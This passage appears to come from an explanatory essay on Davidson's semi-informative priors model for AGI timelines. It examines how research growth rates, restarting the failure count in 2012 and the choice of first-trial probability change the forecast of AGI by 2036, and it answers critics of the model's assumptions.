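The fraction is there because a field that has grown slowly has a large stock compared with its current number of researchers. Twelvefold growth is equivalent to 59 years of typical research, so the forecast is 59/(300 + 159 + 59 − 1), or about 11%.

The forecast would also be about 11% for a field that had grown by 21% all along, because its additional trials after 2020 would be roughly offset by additional failures before then. Davidson therefore thinks that a forecaster who suspects slower growth in the past can use the expected future rate for the whole period without much error.

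A change in growth in 2012 is more relevant to the question about deep learning. The next table applies the same method to different forms that change could take, assuming a first-trial probability of 1/300 per year and typical growth of 4.3%.

| Growth in the number of AI researchers | Probability of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 11% a year throughout | 8.0% |
| Level break: an extra doubling in 2012, otherwise 11% | 8.7% |
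| Burst: 21% from 2012 to 2020, otherwise 11% | 9.5% |
| Slope break in 2012: 21% from then on | 12.9% |
| Slope break in 2020: 21% from then on | 11.4% |

A level break or a burst adds at most 1.5 points to the forecast, while a slope break in 2012 adds almost 5. If the number of researchers grew in the same kind of burst as NeurIPS attendance, the break has little effect on the forecast.

The slope breaks also require many more researchers. Growth of 21% a year from 2020 would make the number of researchers 21 times larger by 2036. That would mean about 470,000 researchers if we start from the 22,400 authors in 2019, or more than four million if we start from the estimate of 200,000. The first total is easy to imagine, but the second would probably require the field to hire many people who are not researchers today.

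### Restarting the clock in 2012

A forecaster can also respond to deep learning by changing the regime start-time, which is when the serious attempt at AGI began. If it began in 2012, there were only eight failed years by 2020 instead of 64. This raises the forecast from 4.2% to 5.0% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and from 8.9% to 13% with 1/100.

The restart makes more difference at 1/100 because 64 failures are stronger evidence against a hopeful forecast than against a sceptical one. The table shows the effect for years and researcher-years, with researcher-years growing by 11% throughout.

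| First-trial probability per year | Years, from 1956 | Years, from 2012 | Researcher-years, from 1956 | Researcher-years, from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 11% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 13% | 13% | 25% |

The first-trial probability has the largest effect. Raising it from 1/1000 to 1/100 multiplies the forecast by between four and eight, depending on the column. Counting researcher-years instead of years roughly doubles the forecast in most rows. The restart never quite doubles it, and hardly changes it at the sceptical end.

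The formula contains γ and n only as a sum, so removing 56 failures has the same effect as reducing γ by 56. Restarting the clock in 2012 with a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to keeping the 1956 start and using 1/244, a small change within a range of 1/1000 to 1/100. But restarting at 1/100 is equivalent to using 1/44 from 1956, which is higher than 1/50, the highest value Davidson thinks anyone could easily justify.

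Many forecasters would not commit to one first-trial probability. Someone who began in 1956 with equal confidence in 1/100 and 1/1000 should have become more sceptical by 2020. The first value implied a 61% chance of reaching 2020 without AGI and the second a 94% chance, so the weights should now be 39% and 61%. The combined forecast is 4.4%. If the count starts in 2012, eight years without AGI hardly change the weights, and the forecast is 7.1%. Starting in 2012 instead of 1956 therefore matters more to an undecided forecaster than to one committed to 1/300.

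Starting in 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning as a system of symbols, lowers the forecast at 1/300 to 2.3%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, lowers it to 0.22%. Davidson points out that this gives a year in the ancient world the same weight as a modern one. When he weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the 5000 BC start gave between 2.7% and 3.1%.

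### From more research to a new regime

A break in research effort could support a restart through the following argument:

1. The amount of machine learning research began to grow much faster around 2012.
2. It did so because deep learning had turned the pursuit of AGI into a serious attempt for the first time.
3. Failures before the first serious attempt say very little about the chance of success after it.
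4. Forecasters should therefore count failures only from about 2012.

The third premise nearly repeats the definition of a regime start-time, so the argument depends on the first two. Evidence for the first premise is mixed because the available data series conflict.

One objection to the second premise is that new researchers followed success. Many people joined the field because they had heard about the ImageNet result and the results that followed. A forecaster who has already taken those results into account learns little more from the arrival of people who were reacting to them.

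Davidson agrees that growth in research is evidence about progress, and considers it a drawback that the model leaves it out. The person isolated since 1956 could reasonably learn something from a sudden rise in the number of researchers, because they have no other news of the field, but someone who can read about the results would learn much less from it.

Even for the isolated forecaster, a surge in interest would be an unreliable sign. The same argument would have justified restarting the count of failed years in 1980, when the expert systems boom began. A forecaster who restarted it then and again in 2012 would never have counted more than 32 years, no matter how many methods had failed.

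Another objection is that extra researchers bring diminishing returns, because they may duplicate one another's work or compete for problems that only a few of them can work on. Percentage counting already allows for much of this, because each trial needs more researcher-years than the one before. Davidson also considered adjusting for people working on the same thing at the same time. He left this out because it would slow progress in a typical field by the same proportion, and his results depend only on how AI compares with such a field.

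This reply defends the trial count but weakens the case for restarting it. In the model, extra researchers produce more trials in the same series, so a forecaster who counts researcher-years has already included the surge in effort. Using the surge as a reason to discard old failures counts it twice, unless something else shows that the new trials differ in kind.

Supporters of a restart could reply that only deep learning research matters. The stock of that research started small, so it could double many times even if the total number of machine learning researchers stayed on trend. Suppose, for illustration, that the stock of deep learning researcher-years grew by 40% a year from 2012 to 2020 and grows by 20% a year afterwards. With a 2012 start and a yearly first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast is 16%, compared with 11% when all AI research is counted and grows by 11% a year.

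But fast growth before 2020 also adds many failed trials. Eight years of 40% growth contain as many trials as 64 years of typical growth, enough to replace all the failures that the restart removed. The higher forecast comes entirely from assuming fast growth after 2020. If growth had slowed to 11% in 2020, the forecast would be 9.9%, slightly lower than for AI research as a whole.

If only deep learning is counted, the number of trials also depends on the starting stock of researcher-years. Growth from 1 researcher-year to 100 counts as 463 trials, as many as growth from 10,000 to a million. A forecaster has to decide how much earlier work belongs to deep learning. Including older neural network research means a larger starting stock, slower percentage growth and fewer trials.

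The best argument for a restart doesn't depend on a surge in effort. If 10,000 researchers abandon a method that could never have produced AGI and take up one that might, their old failures become almost irrelevant, even though the number of researchers hasn't changed. Davidson's own late start date, 2000, is roughly when $1 billion could first buy enough computing power to match one estimate of what the human brain does, so it doesn't depend on the number of researchers either. The later break in the growth of computing power, and any break in investment, would also be separate evidence for a new regime.

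This argument requires a judgement about which methods could lead to AGI, which the isolated forecaster can't make. Someone who does make it has good reason to use a later start, but should not present the result as a pure outside view. Davidson compromises by dividing his confidence between start dates. His central estimate gives 15% of the weight to a late start and 85% to 1956, while his high estimate gives 80% to the late start.

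### Does a first-trial probability mean anything?

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) examines the model's assumptions and diagrams its structure. It concludes that the forecast relies very heavily on the first-trial probability, which depends on a subjective choice of historical comparisons. It still finds the approach useful, and takes the results as a reason not to dismiss the possibility of AGI this century.

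That examination gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, but 4% is his calendar-year forecast for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4%, or 1/25, would raise that forecast to 15%.

Some critics think the first-trial probability is not only subjective but doesn't describe anything, because research is not a series of attempts with equal chances. Thousands of inventors working for centuries in ancient Greece would not have produced an electric light bulb. By the late nineteenth century the necessary materials and knowledge existed, and inventors had produced dozens of designs. The chance of success in the first year of such a history has no bearing on the chance in the last year.

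Trial and error sometimes resembles the model. Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant materials for his filament, and before each test he had little reason to expect more from it than from the last. But his search was a short period near the end of a much longer history of attempts. The critics accept a constant chance of success over a period like that but object to applying it to the whole history.

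Davidson's first answer is that the probabilities describe what a forecaster should believe, not a physical property of each year. A forecaster who doesn't know whether AI research resembles Greek workshops or Edison's laboratory still has to assign some probability to success next year. That probability should fall as failures accumulate, as it does in the model.

The second is that a later regime start-time can exclude the hopeless early years. The light bulb example then supports a late start, because attempts made before the necessary knowledge existed are weak evidence about later ones. It doesn't show which year to choose, and the chance of success probably rises gradually instead of jumping from zero on one date.

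His third answer is a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements. The chance of success is very low at first, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. He adjusts the inputs so that this model and the simple one both give a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of research. The forecast for 2036 is then 5.4% with two required achievements and 6.9% with 100, compared with 4.2% in the simple model. He gets similar results when the achievements have to happen in order.

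In an appendix he drops the idea of trials altogether. The model's inputs also define a probability distribution over the total amount of time, research or computing power that AGI will require. A forecaster can judge that distribution directly, without believing that each year is a separate attempt. He argues that other reasonable distributions would change the forecast by less than a factor of two if the forecaster's views about the difficulty of AGI stayed the same, though he admits the argument isn't conclusive.

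These answers deal well with the complaint that equal chances are unrealistic, but less well with the complaint about the first-trial probability. The comparison between the simple and more complex models fixes the chance of success in the first century at 25%. Critics who think nobody can know that chance, or who would put it near zero, have no reason to accept any of the forecasts. The model can represent their view with a much lower first-trial probability, but it can't show they are wrong.

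The agreement between the models also depends on not knowing how many achievements are still missing. In another calculation, Davidson starts from Laplace's 50% and assumes that researchers have been attempting every missing achievement since 1956. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20% if one achievement is missing, 4% if two are, and 0.8% if three are. Knowing the number would therefore change the forecast far more than a break in research effort would, but finding it requires looking at what AI systems can and can't do.
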